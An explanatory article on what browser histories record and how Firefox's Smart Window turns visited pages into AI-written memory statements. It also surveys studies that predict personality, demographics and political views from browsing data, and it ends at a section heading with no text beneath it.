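# Inferring Personality and Interests from Browsing History: What On-Device Profiles Reveal and How They Can Be Protected

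## What does a browser record, and what can be inferred from it?

A browsing history is a web browser's local record of the pages a person has visited, with the address, title and time of each visit. Browsers keep it so that people can find a page again, but it also reveals a good deal about what someone reads, buys, worries about and does for a living. Software can turn it into a profile, a stored set of statements or scores about a person. Advertisers have long built profiles by tracking people across websites. A browser, or an AI assistant inside it, can build one without such tracking because it already has the whole record. It can also pass the record to a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, to get plain sentences about the user, as Firefox's memory feature does.

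Such profiles have ordinary uses, such as ranking search results or suggesting something to read. They also carry risks, since a list of visited pages can point to a person's health, religion, politics or debts. How useful or dangerous a profile is depends first on what the browser records.

### The contents of a browsing history

Mozilla, the organisation that makes the Firefox browser, publishes its source code, so anyone can inspect the layout of its history database. In Mozilla's code, one table has a row for each page, with its address, title, site name, number of visits and latest visit. Another has a row for each visit, with the time, the way the user arrived and the earlier visit that led there. Bookmarks have a table of their own, with titles, folders and dates. A separate file holds what the user has typed into the search bar and into forms on websites, as Mozilla explains in its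 guide to the Firefox "profile". (In that guide the word means a folder of settings and saved data, not a set of conclusions about the user.)

Chrome's record is similar. Google's *chrome.history* reference for extension developers lists what an extension can read with permission: each page's address, title and visit counts, the time of each visit and the visit that preceded it. It also distinguishes eleven ways of reaching a page, including clicking a link, typing the address, submitting a form, and having an advertisement load automatically in a frame. These labels help with inference, because an address that a person types every morning is better evidence of interest than a page that an advert opened.

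Browsing history usually records searches too, because search engines tend to put the search terms in the address of the results page. It can therefore contain the exact wording of a question about a symptom or a loan.

Chrome's history page covers the last 90 days and leaves out Incognito (private) browsing, according to Google's *Check or delete your Chrome browsing history*. If the user has turned on syncing, it also shows pages from their other devices. Velociraptor, a tool for forensic investigators, sorts the visits in a Chrome history file into local ones, synced ones and ones imported from other browsers such as Firefox or Safari. The history on one laptop may therefore include visits from a phone and an old browser, and on a shared computer it may include visits by more than one person.

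### Time spent on a page

Dwell time, meaning how long a person actively stays on a page or site, is the largest gap in the traditional record. A history records when someone opens a page, but not when they switch to another tab or that they spend half an hour scrolling through a single news feed.

Browsers have partly closed this gap. Since 2023 the desktop version of Firefox has stored how long a user spends on each page, and how long they spend typing and scrolling, according to Mozilla's *Browsing history in Firefox*. That help page dates the change to version 118, but the developers' log, *Enable engagement data on release*, gives 119. Firefox keeps these figures on the device without syncing them, deletes them after 60 days and collects none in private windows. Mozilla's code shows that Firefox counts time only for the selected tab of the active window and stops after 60 seconds without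 input. Firefox's phone versions also store viewing time and, according to Mozilla, the search terms that led to a page.

Chrome records a cruder duration for each visit. In the code of Chromium (2014), the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome, this duration runs from opening to closing and includes inactive time, so a tab left open overnight counts for hours. Velociraptor can read this field from the history file, but Google does not make it available to extensions.

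An extension, or anyone else who has only the visit log, has to estimate dwell time. *Reconstructing Detailed Browsing Activities from Browser History* (Kovacs, 2021) tested how well that works. The study recruited Chrome users on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 185 of them kept an extension installed that logged their activity second by second for two weeks. Kovacs then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to reconstruct that activity from the browsing history alone. Kovacs trained the model on 93 of the users and tested it on the other 92.

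In the reconstruction, the forest first estimated whether the browser was in use at each second, based mainly on how close that second was to the visits before and after it and which sites those were. Within browsing sessions, it was right for 80% of seconds, compared with 76% for a simple rule that the browser stays in use for five minutes after each visit. The forest then estimated which site was in front of the user. Because people go back to tabs they already have open, it chose among the next site in the log, the latest site and the two before it. It was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for always picking the latest site.

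Adding up the seconds gave each user's total time per site. On average, these estimates accounted for 92% of the variation in the true times (R² = 0.92). The two simple rules together reached 91%, so nearly all of the signal was in the log itself, and someone with a copy of a person's history could work out roughly where that person's time goes without sophisticated software. The errors, summed over sites, still came to about 30% of a user's total time, probably because a few heavily used sites can produce a high R² even when the estimates for many smaller sites are well off. The method is good enough to rank a person's favourite sites, but much less reliable for estimating the minutes spent on any one of them.

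This 2021 result predates desktop Firefox's own timing, and its sample was unusual because the participants spent about a fifth of their logged time on Mechanical Turk itself. The reference measurements also treated a user as idle after a minute without mouse or keyboard activity, so the "true" time left out most of any film watched without touching either. Firefox's 60-second rule would have much the same effect.

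### Facts, interests and traits

A profile can mix information somebody stated with information a model inferred. Prottasha, Kowsher and colleagues (2025), in *User Profile with Large Language Models*, define a user profile as a collection of key-value pairs, each a label such as "profession" or "hobbies" with its entry. They used Google's Gemini model to write profiles from Wikipedia biographies. Their sample profile of a documentary cameraman lists his date of birth and, in the same format, his dislikes (war, injustice and suffering). Nothing in the profile shows which entries the model inferred.

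The simplest entries in browsing data are details the person disclosed, such as an address typed into a form or an answer to an assistant's question. They may be outdated or untrue, but nobody had to infer them.

An interest is a topic, product or activity that a person attends to repeatedly. A program can find interests largely by counting visits. Forty visits to climbing sites in two months, many of them from typed addresses, are reasonable evidence of an interest in climbing. Firefox already keeps a "frecency" score for each page, which combines how often and how recently the user has visited it. According to Mozilla, Fox Recap, a Firefox extension by students at California State University, Monterey Bay, sorts the history into categories and reports the time spent on different sites. Such counts can be accurate and still mislead, because the forty visits may have been for a present, a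 work project or a relative who climbs.

Page addresses don't state personality traits, so getting from climbing sites to "high in openness" takes a model. This can be a statistical model trained on data from people whose traits researchers measured, or a language model that uses associations learned from text. Both produce an inference, a conclusion about a person that they did not state. Users also find mistakes about traits harder to catch than mistakes about interests, because they know whether they climb but few could say whether their openness is above average.

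### The Big Five and its questionnaires

Psychologists commonly describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity about ideas, art and new experiences), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and trust) and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). They score each person on all five traits rather than sorting people into types.

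The scores come from questionnaires in which people rate statements such as "I start conversations easily" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). For statements that describe the opposite trait, such as "I keep quiet in groups", the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. Someone who answers 4 and 5 to two outgoing statements, and 2 and 3 to two quiet ones, has the quiet answers changed to 4 and 3. The average of 4, 5, 4 and 3 gives an extraversion score of 4.0. Whether that is high depends on how other people score. The score is also somewhat imprecise, because people do not always see themselves clearly and rarely give identical answers a month later. A prediction from browsing is unlikely to match someone's score more closely than their own answers would if they took the questionnaire again.

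Questionnaire answers have two uses. Studies of trait prediction use them as ground truth. Researchers collect browsing data and answers from the same people, train a model on some of those people, and check its predictions on the rest, much as Kovacs did with logged time. A product can instead put the answers straight into the profile. The user fills in the form, and the assistant stores "extraversion: 4.0" without using any browsing data. If that assistant later describes its user as outgoing, this is not evidence that web pages reveal extraversion. A study has the same problem if its model sees the answers it must predict.

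### How to read an accuracy figure

Studies of trait prediction usually report one of three figures. An invented example shows how they differ. Five people have taken an extraversion questionnaire, and a model has predicted their scores.

| Person | Measured score | Predicted score | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 2 |

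Correlation (r) measures how closely the two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both columns average 3. Multiplying each person's two differences from 3 and adding the products gives 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. The squared differences add up to 10 in one column and 2 in the other. Dividing the sum of the products by √(10 × 2), or about 4.47, gives r ≈ 0.45.

Variance explained is the square of the correlation. Here it is 0.20, so the predictions account for a fifth of the differences between these five people. Squaring makes modest correlations look small. For example, an r of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variance.

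Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores, here (2 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 5 = 0.8 points. It is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. Guessing 3 for everybody would give an error of 1.2, so this model has learned something. Real questionnaire scores cluster around the middle much more than these do, so a constant guess can have a small error without distinguishing one person from another. Correlation, by contrast, doesn't detect a constant shift in the predictions. If the model added one point to every prediction, r would stay at 0.45, but the error would rise to 1.4, worse than the constant guess.

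### Three meanings of "on-device"

Companies often reassure users that a feature works "on-device", meaning on the user's own machine. The phrase can refer to the data, the model or the profile, and a promise about one does not cover the others.

| What is on the device | What that means | What can still leave |
|---|---|---|
| The data | The browser stores the history on the user's machine | Copies of pages, if a remote model reads them or the user syncs the history |
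| The model | The software that draws the conclusions runs on the user's machine | The finished profile, if the browser uploads it |
| The profile | The finished statements stay on the user's machine | The pages behind them, if a remote model wrote the statements |

Fox Recap is local in all three senses, since the history, the sorting and the resulting report all stay on the computer. Firefox processes browsing history without sending it to Mozilla, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice*. However, its Shake to Summarize feature summarises a web page locally only on devices that support this, and on others it sends the page's content to a Mozilla server.

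When a user turns on AI history search, Chrome saves the contents of the pages they visit, encrypted, on their own machine, according to Google's *Search your browsing history in Chrome with AI*. At least in early 2025, however, the user's queries and the relevant page data went to Google's servers, where the model produced the answer, as Parmar (2025) reported in *Google Chrome briefly tests AI powered history feature outside the US*. An earlier version of Google's help page said the same, and that human reviewers might look at the data. The later version omits that passage, so it is unclear whether Google changed the practice or only the page.

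## How does a browser turn visited pages into a written profile?

Firefox's Smart Window, an optional browsing mode with a built-in AI assistant, shows the whole process because Mozilla publishes both the code and the instructions it gives to the language model. The assistant stores short statements about the user, called memories, and reuses them in later answers. Mozilla's May 2026 help page, *Memories in Smart Window*, gives examples such as "Researches local hiking trails" and "Plans trips to Austin". Mozilla began the rollout in the United States and Canada with Firefox 150.

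In 2012, long before language models could write statements about a user from a list of page titles, Mozilla had a prototype called about:profile that built a profile of the user from their browsing history.

Mozilla changed the Smart Window code several times during 2026. In March and April, Firefox selected the most important pages and sent them to a language model. By June, Mozilla had replaced this with a version that processes browsing sessions one at a time. More details of the March and April version are public. To show how it worked, this section uses an invented user, Nadia, who visits twelve pages in a week.

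### Reading and filtering the history

Before reading any browsing history, Firefox checks that the user has accepted the Smart Window terms and allowed it to learn from browsing, and that a Smart Window is active. On the first run, it reads up to 3,000 visits from the last 60 days, starting with the most recent. Repeat visits count toward this limit, so a page opened fifty times counts as fifty visits.

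Later runs cover only new visits, up to 500. In March, Mozilla's scheduler checked for new activity every two minutes but started a run only after 30 new pages, and at most once every six hours. According to the May help page, a noticeable change in what the user browses could also trigger an update.

Firefox next drops pages that look sensitive. In Mozilla's March code, it skips a page if the title contains a blocklisted word, or if the title or address contains a sensitive keyword, an email address, a phone number or a similar identifier. Mozilla's April tests check that the filter removes titles such as "Divorce attorney in California" and "Cancer treatment options and therapy". The filter runs on the device before Firefox sends anything. Mozilla's January version had no such filter, so all checks for sensitive topics happened after the titles had left the computer.

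The filter only matches words, so a page titled "What your results mean" would probably get through, whatever the results were. Firefox loads the English blocklist, so a German or French title about an illness could get through too.

This step removes two of Nadia's twelve pages: her webmail inbox, which has her email address in its title, and a page called "Mortgage rates compared".

### Ranking the pages

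Firefox groups the remaining visits into sessions, starting a new one after a gap of more than 15 minutes or once the current one has lasted more than two hours. Nadia's visits fall into four sessions.

Firefox then gives each title an importance score:

importance = frecency percentile × (all sessions ÷ sessions with this title) × recency factor

The frecency percentile is the page's position, from 0 to 100, when Firefox sorts all the pages it has read by their frecency scores. Mozilla designed the recency factor to fall from 1 towards 0.5 as a page gets older, with half of that fall in the first 14 days:

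recency factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^(age in days ÷ 14)

A title last seen two weeks ago should therefore keep 75% of its score, but in the March code it kept the full score because of a programming mistake. To find when a session began and ended, the code first discards every visit record that is not a plain number. The records are never plain numbers, so no times remain, and Firefox treats every title as if the user had just seen it. Mozilla's test accepts a missing time, so it would not catch the mistake. Recency still has some effect because it is part of frecency.

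Nadia's ten remaining pages get these scores, rounded to whole numbers:

| Page title | Sessions (of 4) | Frecency percentile | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office projector manual | 1 | 75 | 300 |
| Vienna in three days | 1 | 67 | 267 |
| Night trains from Paris to Vienna | 1 | 58 | 233 |
| Search: night train Vienna | 1 | 42 | 167 |
| Gluten-free flour blends compared | 1 | 33 | 133 |
| Gluten-free sourdough for beginners | 3 | 83 | 111 |
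| Search: best gluten-free flour | 1 | 25 | 100 |
| City news front page | 4 | 92 | 92 |
| How to feed a rice-flour starter | 1 | 17 | 67 |
| Search: gluten-free starter | 1 | 8 | 33 |

The projector manual, which Nadia opened once for work, ranks first, while the bread recipe she returned to in three sessions ranks sixth. The formula gives more weight to rare pages, much as a search engine gives more weight to a word that appears in few documents. This lowers the rank of pages like the news site, which reveal little about any one person, but also of pages that someone keeps going back to, which are better evidence of an interest.

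Firefox has room for all ten of Nadia's pages, so their order doesn't affect which ones it uses. With thousands of visits, the order determines which pages are included. On a first run in March, Mozilla's code kept the top 100 titles and the searches from the top ten sessions, so Firefox read far more than it sent. In January the limit was 60 titles. If someone rereads the same few pages, those pages could be left out in favor of pages opened once, although a forum would be less affected because every thread has its own title.

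### Writing the statements

Firefox puts the titles and searches, with their scores, into two tables and sends them to a Mozilla server in batches. Each title includes the name of its site. In Mozilla's April code, the tables do not include full page addresses or visit times. Each request also includes an access token for the user's Mozilla account, which Smart Window requires.

Under Mozilla's prompt from March, the language model must extract as many memories as it can. Each memory must describe an interest or behaviour in 4 to 10 words and be supported by at least three records. The model may use each record for only one memory. For each memory, it lists its evidence, picks a category and an intent from fixed lists, writes a sentence or two of reasoning, and gives a score from 1 to 5.

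That score mostly reflects where the evidence came from and does not estimate how likely the statement is to be true. Under the guidelines, a memory typically scores at most 1 if it comes from recent page visits, at most 2 if it comes from searches, and 2 or 3 if it comes from several sources. A memory from recent chats can score 4, and normally only something the user has said explicitly can score 5.

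Mozilla doesn't ask the model for personality traits and tells it to exclude health, finance, politics, religion and other private matters. It also tells the model not to claim too much and to write "looked for" unless the records show a purchase. But one example answer in the same prompt, "Cooks Mediterranean seafood from TasteAtlas recipes", does claim too much, because visits to recipe pages show that someone read recipes, not that they cooked anything.

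From Nadia's pages the model might write two memories:

- "Looks for gluten-free sourdough bread recipes", supported by five records.
- "Plans night train trip to Vienna", supported by three.

The projector manual has the highest score, but it produces no statement because no other record resembles it. The three-record rule helps keep one-off visits out of the profile. However, Firefox's April code does not count the evidence in the model's answer, so the rule depends on the model following instructions. The code does reject statements that are too long and force the score into the range from 1 to 5.

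The prompts Firefox uses may also differ from the ones in its source code. Mozilla's *AI Window Prompts* describes a collection of prompts from which Firefox chooses while it is running, based on the model in use and the prompt version.

### Removing duplicates and sensitive statements

In the April version, Firefox then made two more requests to the language model. In one, it sent the new statements along with all the stored ones and asked the model to group those with the same general idea. If a new statement repeated an old one, Firefox kept only the old one. For example, if Nadia read more about bread flour a month later, Firefox would discard a new statement about it.

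Firefox stored the profile locally, but each time it wrote new memories, it sent the existing profile back to the server for comparison.

The other request asked the model to remove sensitive statements. Mozilla's list covers health, money, legal trouble, politics, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and contact details, with examples such as "Tracks mortgage refinance rates" and "Searches about pregnancy tests online". If Firefox could not read the model's answer, it saved none of the new memories. Because the filter works on finished statements, it can keep a sensitive one out of the profile, but the page titles behind it have already reached the server.

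Nadia's bread memory would probably pass the filter, because it reads like a note about cooking. Mozilla gives "Prefers vegan recipes and cuisine" as an example of a good memory. But many people avoid gluten because they have coeliac disease, so anyone who reads the memory could guess at a health condition the filter was meant to keep out. A check that looks at one sentence at a time is likely to miss this kind of clue.

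### Storing memories and using them in a chat

Firefox saves the surviving memories in a file called memories.json.lz4, in the folder that holds the user's settings. Mozilla's March code compresses this file but does not encrypt it. Each entry contains the statement, its category and intent, the score, the time of the last update and the model's reasoning. Mozilla asks the model to explain why the chosen records form a pattern, so the reasoning may well mention the pages themselves. The sensitivity filter checked only the short statements, not the reasoning.

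When the user asks the assistant something, Firefox selects relevant memories. In January, according to Mozilla's code from that month, it sent the question to a language model, which sorted it into categories, and then picked every memory in those categories. By March, Firefox selected memories on the device. A small model turns the question and each memory into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Firefox compares the lists and keeps up to five memories with a similarity of at least 0.22, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. A developer comment in the Mozilla bug report *The Window Switcher button is missing when "Never remember history" is enabled* also describes this step as local inference.

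If Nadia asks what to bake on Saturday, Firefox would probably attach the bread memory and leave out the one about Vienna. Firefox then sends the question and the memory to a Mozilla server, which forwards them to an outside company's language model. According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, as posted in November 2026, the outside model receives Mozilla's internet address instead of the user's. This hides where the request came from, but the text can still reveal things about the user.

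If a question concerns past browsing, the assistant may also look through page titles and addresses, open the relevant pages in the background and add their contents to the request. When it treats a question as a web search, it may use memories to adjust the search terms. A search company could then receive "gluten-free" from someone who typed only "bakery near me".

### What stays on the device

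The table below shows how the steps divide under the default settings. The column on what leaves the device describes the March and April code, except for the last row, which is based on the November notice.

| Step | Where it happens | What leaves the device |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, filtering and ranking the history | User's machine | Nothing |
| Writing and filtering memories | Mozilla server | Page titles with site names, searches, chat messages, existing memories |
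| Storing memories | User's machine | Nothing |
| Choosing memories for a question | User's machine | Nothing |
| Answering the question | Mozilla server, then an outside model | The question, relevant memories, relevant page contents |

The history and the finished profile are therefore stored on the device, but the model that writes the profile does not run there. Mozilla wrote in its May help page that memories stay on the device and that "the data is not accessible to Mozilla". This can only be true of storage, because a Mozilla server has to process the titles to summarise them. Mozilla promises not to keep the data after processing and not to train models on Smart Window interactions. Users have to trust the first promise, because the public browser code does not show what happens on the server.

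Users can avoid the Mozilla server by choosing a different model endpoint, the address where a model receives its requests. If another company runs that endpoint, that company's privacy terms apply. A technically minded user could in principle keep the model local as well by running it on their own machine.

### The session-based version

By June 2026 the pipeline no longer treated visits and chats separately. Mozilla's tests from that month merge page visits, searches and chat messages in chronological order and group them into sessions, so the language model receives what Nadia read about Vienna alongside what she asked the assistant that evening. The added context probably produces better memories, but it also brings together two kinds of private information. The test data also include a viewing time for each visit, so Firefox's record of dwell time may reach this part of the browser,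 though the tests don't show whether it affects the memories.

Mozilla's code overview of 3 December describes an on-device check that removes sessions with nothing to extract, such as those without any search, usable title or meaningful chat. Firefox sends every other session to the language model, even one with a single search. The overview does not mention a step that picks the top 100 titles, so the new version may well send more of the history than the old one. Firefox then uses a single request to remove sensitive statements and those too general or short-lived to be useful.

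Mozilla also widened the detector for personal identifiers. Mozilla's April overview lists American and Canadian government ID numbers, bank and card details, email and postal addresses, phone numbers and network addresses. The December list adds French and British government ID numbers, including NHS patient numbers.

### Memories from before the user switched the feature on

Firefox reads 60 days of history on the first run, so it can write memories about browsing from before the user had heard of Smart Window. In March 2026, a reviewer who tried the beta found memories based on searches and site visits from months earlier. The forum post *I was reading a review of Firefox's experimental Smart Window feature* quotes the reviewer, who called this the "creepiest" part of the feature and objected that Firefox had given no warning. According to the reviewer, Mozilla admitted a mistake and promised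 to limit memories to what users do after they opt in.

The reviewer also wrote that the history had gone to third-party AI models. But according to Mozilla's documents, its own server processes the history, and outside models receive only the relevant memories and page contents along with a question.

It isn't clear that Mozilla made the change it promised. Two months later, its help page still described a first run over as much as 60 days of browsing. According to the same page, Firefox may also use pages visited while Smart Window was closed, once the user returns to it. Mozilla's November notice allows activity from ordinary windows, with no starting date, but like the help page it excludes private windows. For now, anyone who doesn't want old browsing in the profile would need to clear the history or turn off learning from browsing before any memories form.

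### Controls, expiry and deletion

Users can read their memories in the Firefox settings and delete them individually or all at once. They can turn memories off for a single chat, see which ones were used in an answer, and ask for the answer again without them. In early 2026, Mozilla replaced the single switch that controlled learning with separate settings for browsing and chats. As of May, users could not ask the assistant to remember something specific, and memories did not sync between devices.

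Turning off both learning settings stops new memories, but the assistant keeps using existing ones. A tester reported the resulting confusion in March 2026 (rdoghi, in *The Memories toggle button is displayed as ON*), and Mozilla closed the report without a fix. The May help page explains the behaviour and advises people who want no personalised answers to delete their memories as well.

Memories now expire "after a limited period" unless later activity suggests that they are still relevant, according to Mozilla's November notice, which does not specify the period. The December code overview describes regular maintenance that ages memories and deletes those that have decayed, even when there is nothing new to learn from. The file format changed to support this kind of calculation, and the conversion to the new format computes a "strength" for each memory. In mid-2026 a Mozilla developer,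 cdipersio, fixed a conversion fault that had let memories from before 30 March stop the whole list from loading (*Memories in v1 schema pre-source field do not convert to v2*).

In May 2026 Mozilla said that clearing the browsing history did not delete memories, because Firefox stores them separately. From Firefox 150, clearing the history also removes Smart Window chats, according to a Mozilla task (omarg, in *Update Clear browsing data and cookies to clear Chat Conversations*). Someone who cleared everything in that version could therefore lose the pages and the chats while Firefox kept the conclusions it had drawn from them, along with the model's reasoning.

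Mozilla has since prepared a remedy in the session-based version, where Firefox records which pages and chats each session came from so that a "revocation hook" can find the matching sessions when the user deletes those pages or chats. The December overview describes the purpose of these records but not a working deletion step, and Mozilla does not promise one in the November privacy notice. Until Mozilla confirms that this deletion works, it is safer to delete memories separately, on their own settings page.

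## How much do visited pages reveal about personality?

Mozilla asks its language model for interests, not personality traits. Another developer could ask for traits as well, and researchers have been testing since at least 2012 whether browsing data contain enough information to infer traits. They usually train a statistical model on browsing data and questionnaire answers from some volunteers, then check its predictions for the others. These models can predict gender well but usually predict personality only modestly better than guessing.

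### The personality of a website's audience

*Personality and Website Choice* (Kosinski, Stillwell and colleagues, 2012), an early study from the University of Cambridge and Microsoft Research, profiled websites rather than individuals. It used data from myPersonality, a Facebook application that gave people a 100-question Big Five test and showed them their scores. More than 153,000 of the application's users had also shared their Facebook Likes for nearly 75,000 websites, and the researchers averaged the scores of everyone who had Liked each site. In addition, 10,897 users reported how often they visited 23 chosen sites.

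The two sources gave similar profiles for the same site, with an average correlation of 0.83. In both, the audience of deviantART, a site for sharing artwork, scored high on openness and low on extraversion.

These averages are a poor guide to any one visitor. People who Liked deviantART were about 0.4 standard deviations less extraverted than average (a standard deviation is the typical distance between one person's score and the mean). If that audience's scores follow a bell curve with the usual spread, about a third of them are more extraverted than the average person in the sample. Most sites were less distinctive than deviantART. Kosinski and colleagues concluded that browsing records could predict an individual's personality, but they did not test this.

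### Categories and timestamps instead of addresses

To protect its users, a company might discard the exact addresses they visit and keep only the type of site. Lien, Bai and Chen (2019), in *Visited Websites May Reveal Users' Demographic Information and Personality*, tested whether that hides personal traits. They used a Chrome extension to collect 12.8 million page visits from 672 people, 513 of whom finished a personality test. The test measured the Big Five and a sixth trait, honesty-humility, each on a scale from 0 to 50.

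A commercial service sorted more than 4 million addresses into 88 categories, such as shopping or search engines. Facebook, Google Search, Gmail and YouTube were so popular that each got its own category. The models used only the share of each person's visits that went to each category and the hours when that person usually browsed.

Standard regression models predicted trait scores with root-mean-square errors of 5.2 to 6.0 points. (This measure is similar to the average size of a miss but gives large misses more weight.) Lien and colleagues acknowledge that these models may do little better than giving everyone the average score. Grouping people with similar browsing and training a separate model for each group reduced the errors to between 5.0 and 5.6 points. For openness, the best model's error fell from 5.38 to 5.05. If guessing the average would give an error of roughly 5.38, the improvement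 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between predicted and true scores. That estimate is probably too high, because it compares the best of four models in each case.

Gender was easier to predict. The best models got it right for about 70% of people, compared with 55% for the study's baseline. For relationship status, accuracy rose only from 47% to 51%.

Hiding the exact addresses therefore does not hide traits, although there was little trait information to hide. In *When Simpler Data Does Not Imply Less Information*, Park, Matic and colleagues (2017) removed even more. They studied 61 smartphone users in Spain, whose mobile internet traffic passed through the researchers' server for at least 30 days. They tried to predict whether each person's trait score was in the higher or lower half, using four levels of access.

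| Level of access | What the model could use | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Times | When the phone exchanged data | Many apps and connected devices |
| Headers | Also the destination, the amount of data and the type of request | Internet providers and mobile operators |
| Site categories | The topic of each site, looked up from its name | Advertising exchanges, internet providers |
| Page content | The topics of public, unencrypted pages | Anyone who has the full addresses |

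The times alone placed 69% of people in the correct half for extraversion, and the other three levels gave similar results. Much of the signal came from activity on weekend nights and how much people's weekday mornings varied. For conscientiousness, the headers placed 75% of people in the correct half after the researchers filtered out traffic that apps generate by themselves. Site categories worked best for openness. No level of access worked for agreeableness or neuroticism.

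Encryption would have made little difference to these results, because it hides the content of a page but not the time of the visit, the site name or the amount of data transferred.

### Demographics, moral values and politics

*Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) had a much larger sample and could compare many kinds of personal information. The researchers recruited 7,633 Americans: 5,008 shared a month of desktop browsing and 2,625 shared a month of phone data. The sample came close to the census on age and income but had too few Hispanic and Black participants. The researchers kept only site names, visit counts and time spent from the browsing data.

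The participants answered questions about five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and ten basic values, such as security and achievement, but did not take a Big Five test. Kalimeri and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who has an attribute above a random person who lacks it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect model gives 100%.

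| Attribute | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gender | 90% |
| Ethnicity | 74% |
| Being a parent | 72% |
| Age group | 71% |
| Democrat or Republican | 70% |
| Five moral concerns | 58% (fairness) to 67% (purity) |
| Ten basic values | about 60% |
| Income bracket | 60% |
| Education level | 59% |

For the moral concerns, the researchers split people into high and low scorers at the median. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 58% then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, and an AUC of 67% to about 0.37.

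Among the most active users, adding sites beyond a person's 40 or so most visited made little difference to the models' predictions. A short list of someone's most visited sites may therefore be nearly as revealing as the full list, at least for attributes like these.

The results for politics were weaker in Germany. In *Predicting political attitudes from web tracking data*, Kirkizh, Ulloa and colleagues (2024) analyzed 19 million visits by 1,003 people over three months in 2019, along with the participants' answers to 15 questions on topics such as immigration, climate change, democracy and trust in the police. They dropped visits shorter than a minute, sorted the remaining sites into categories and trained several kinds of model.

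Of the 15 predictions, only interest in politics (r = 0.15) and support for a democratic political system (r = 0.13) passed their test. The second failed when the test was repeated more times. For many attitudes, the variance explained was negative, meaning the model did worse than giving everyone the average answer. The same models were better at predicting demographic facts such as age and gender.

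The gap between the two studies is probably due in part to how they categorized sites. Kirkizh and colleagues put all news sites into one group, whereas Kalimeri and colleagues kept the site names, and foxnews.com and huffingtonpost.com were among the best indicators of a person's moral outlook. A browser with the full history also has the names, so the German result may understate what a browser could infer. But the studies also covered different questions. Which of two rival parties someone chooses is a broader question than whether they think immigrants take jobs, and American news habits follow party lines closely.

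### News articles, search results and the user's own words

Site names don't show what people read on a site. Researchers at Keio University and the company behind Yahoo! Japan instead used the individual articles that people opened on a news service. *Estimation of Personality Traits using News Browsing Logs*, the Keio laboratory's summary, describes a method that treats each reader as a document and each article as a word in it, so that techniques for finding similar documents can find similar readers. The method also uses statistics on how long each person spent on articles.

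In *Estimation of User Personality Traits on the Web Using Multi-Task Learning*, Hamanaka, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) added search queries to the browsing data and trained models on 8,871 users who had taken a Big Five questionnaire. They report an AUC of 0.634 for agreeableness, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 if they split the scores at the median. The models also used reading times, but it is unclear how much these contributed. That matters here because newer versions of Firefox have begun to record how long users spend on a page.

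In *Individual Text Corpora Predict Openness, Interests, Knowledge and Level of Education*, Hofmann, Jansen and colleagues (2024) asked German speakers to download their Google search histories. They then collected the text of the pages in those histories, an average of 5 million words for each of 214 people.

For each person, Hofmann and colleagues trained word2vec, a fairly simple program that learns which words appear in similar contexts. They then measured how close that person's 2,500 most frequent words were to words linked with openness, such as "wise". A second model learned from 179 people how these measurements relate to openness scores on a questionnaire. On the other 35 people, the selected model explained 35% of the variance in openness scores, or a correlation of about 0.59. They suggest that search histories could supplement or even replace psychological questionnaires.

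Part of the signal may come from what people write instead of what they read. In *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023) trained a model on comments by 1,105 users of Reddit, a discussion site, who had filled in a Big Five questionnaire. For users outside the training data, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with their questionnaire scores.

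The researchers then applied this model to 10,050 other users and tried to recover its predictions from a short story that each user had read and praised. The correlation fell to 0.13. The second model was somewhat disadvantaged because it had only one story per person, but its task was easier in one respect, because its target was another model's prediction instead of a questionnaire score. A browsing history contains both text the user has read and text the user has written, in the form of searches.

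### Why small test samples flatter a model

Hofmann and colleagues' figure of 35% came from a single trained model. They also trained the same design 100 times with different random starting values and tested each version on the same 35 people. The average correlation was 0.28, and only 32 of the 100 correlations were statistically significant, meaning unlikely to arise by chance. The averaged predictions of all 100 versions explained 20% of the variance.

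With 35 test subjects, a few unusual people can change the result substantially. If the true correlation were 0.28, about 95% of tests this size would give a figure between −0.06 and 0.56. A team that gets a high figure is also more likely to publish it than one that gets a figure near zero.

Trying many models adds to the problem, because the best score is usually partly due to luck. Hofmann and colleagues fitted 12,960 models while looking for a good design, and rightly chose between designs without using the 35 test people. But they had ranked the words for the model using the questionnaire answers of all 214 people, including those 35, so the test was not fully independent. They thought this was unlikely to explain their result, but recommended keeping the test people out of that step in future. They also estimated that a stable result would need around 500 people.

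Park and colleagues studied only 61 people and reported only accuracies above 60%. They tried to predict 18 characteristics, including shopping interests, at four levels of access, for a total of 72 tests. Random guessing would exceed 60% accuracy on 61 people about 6% of the time, so about four or five tests should have passed by luck. At least a dozen exceeded 60%, so there was probably a real signal, but some of the weaker results may be due to chance. They also chose the 30-day minimum and the model settings that worked best on the same people, which would inflate the accuracies.

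A larger, more recent study gives a better idea of what to expect. *Proposal of Big Five Personality Traits Estimation Models* (Yamashita, Hamatani and colleagues at the Japanese mobile operator NTT Docomo, 2025) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.44, depending on the trait, for 7,464 people. The models used all the usage records available from a smartphone, so browsing alone would probably do worse.

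Studies that pair people's full browsing histories with personality tests have been much smaller. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) reports on one by Emily McKinley and colleagues, in which 499 students and 455 members of the public shared up to 90 days of Chrome history. Students who visited AI sites more often scored slightly higher on narcissism and psychopathy. The public sample showed fewer significant links, and the clearest was a modest one with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. Links this weak often change from one sample to the next, and a profile would have almost no basis for calling someone narcissistic because they use ChatGPT a lot.

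### Why demographics and openness show more clearly

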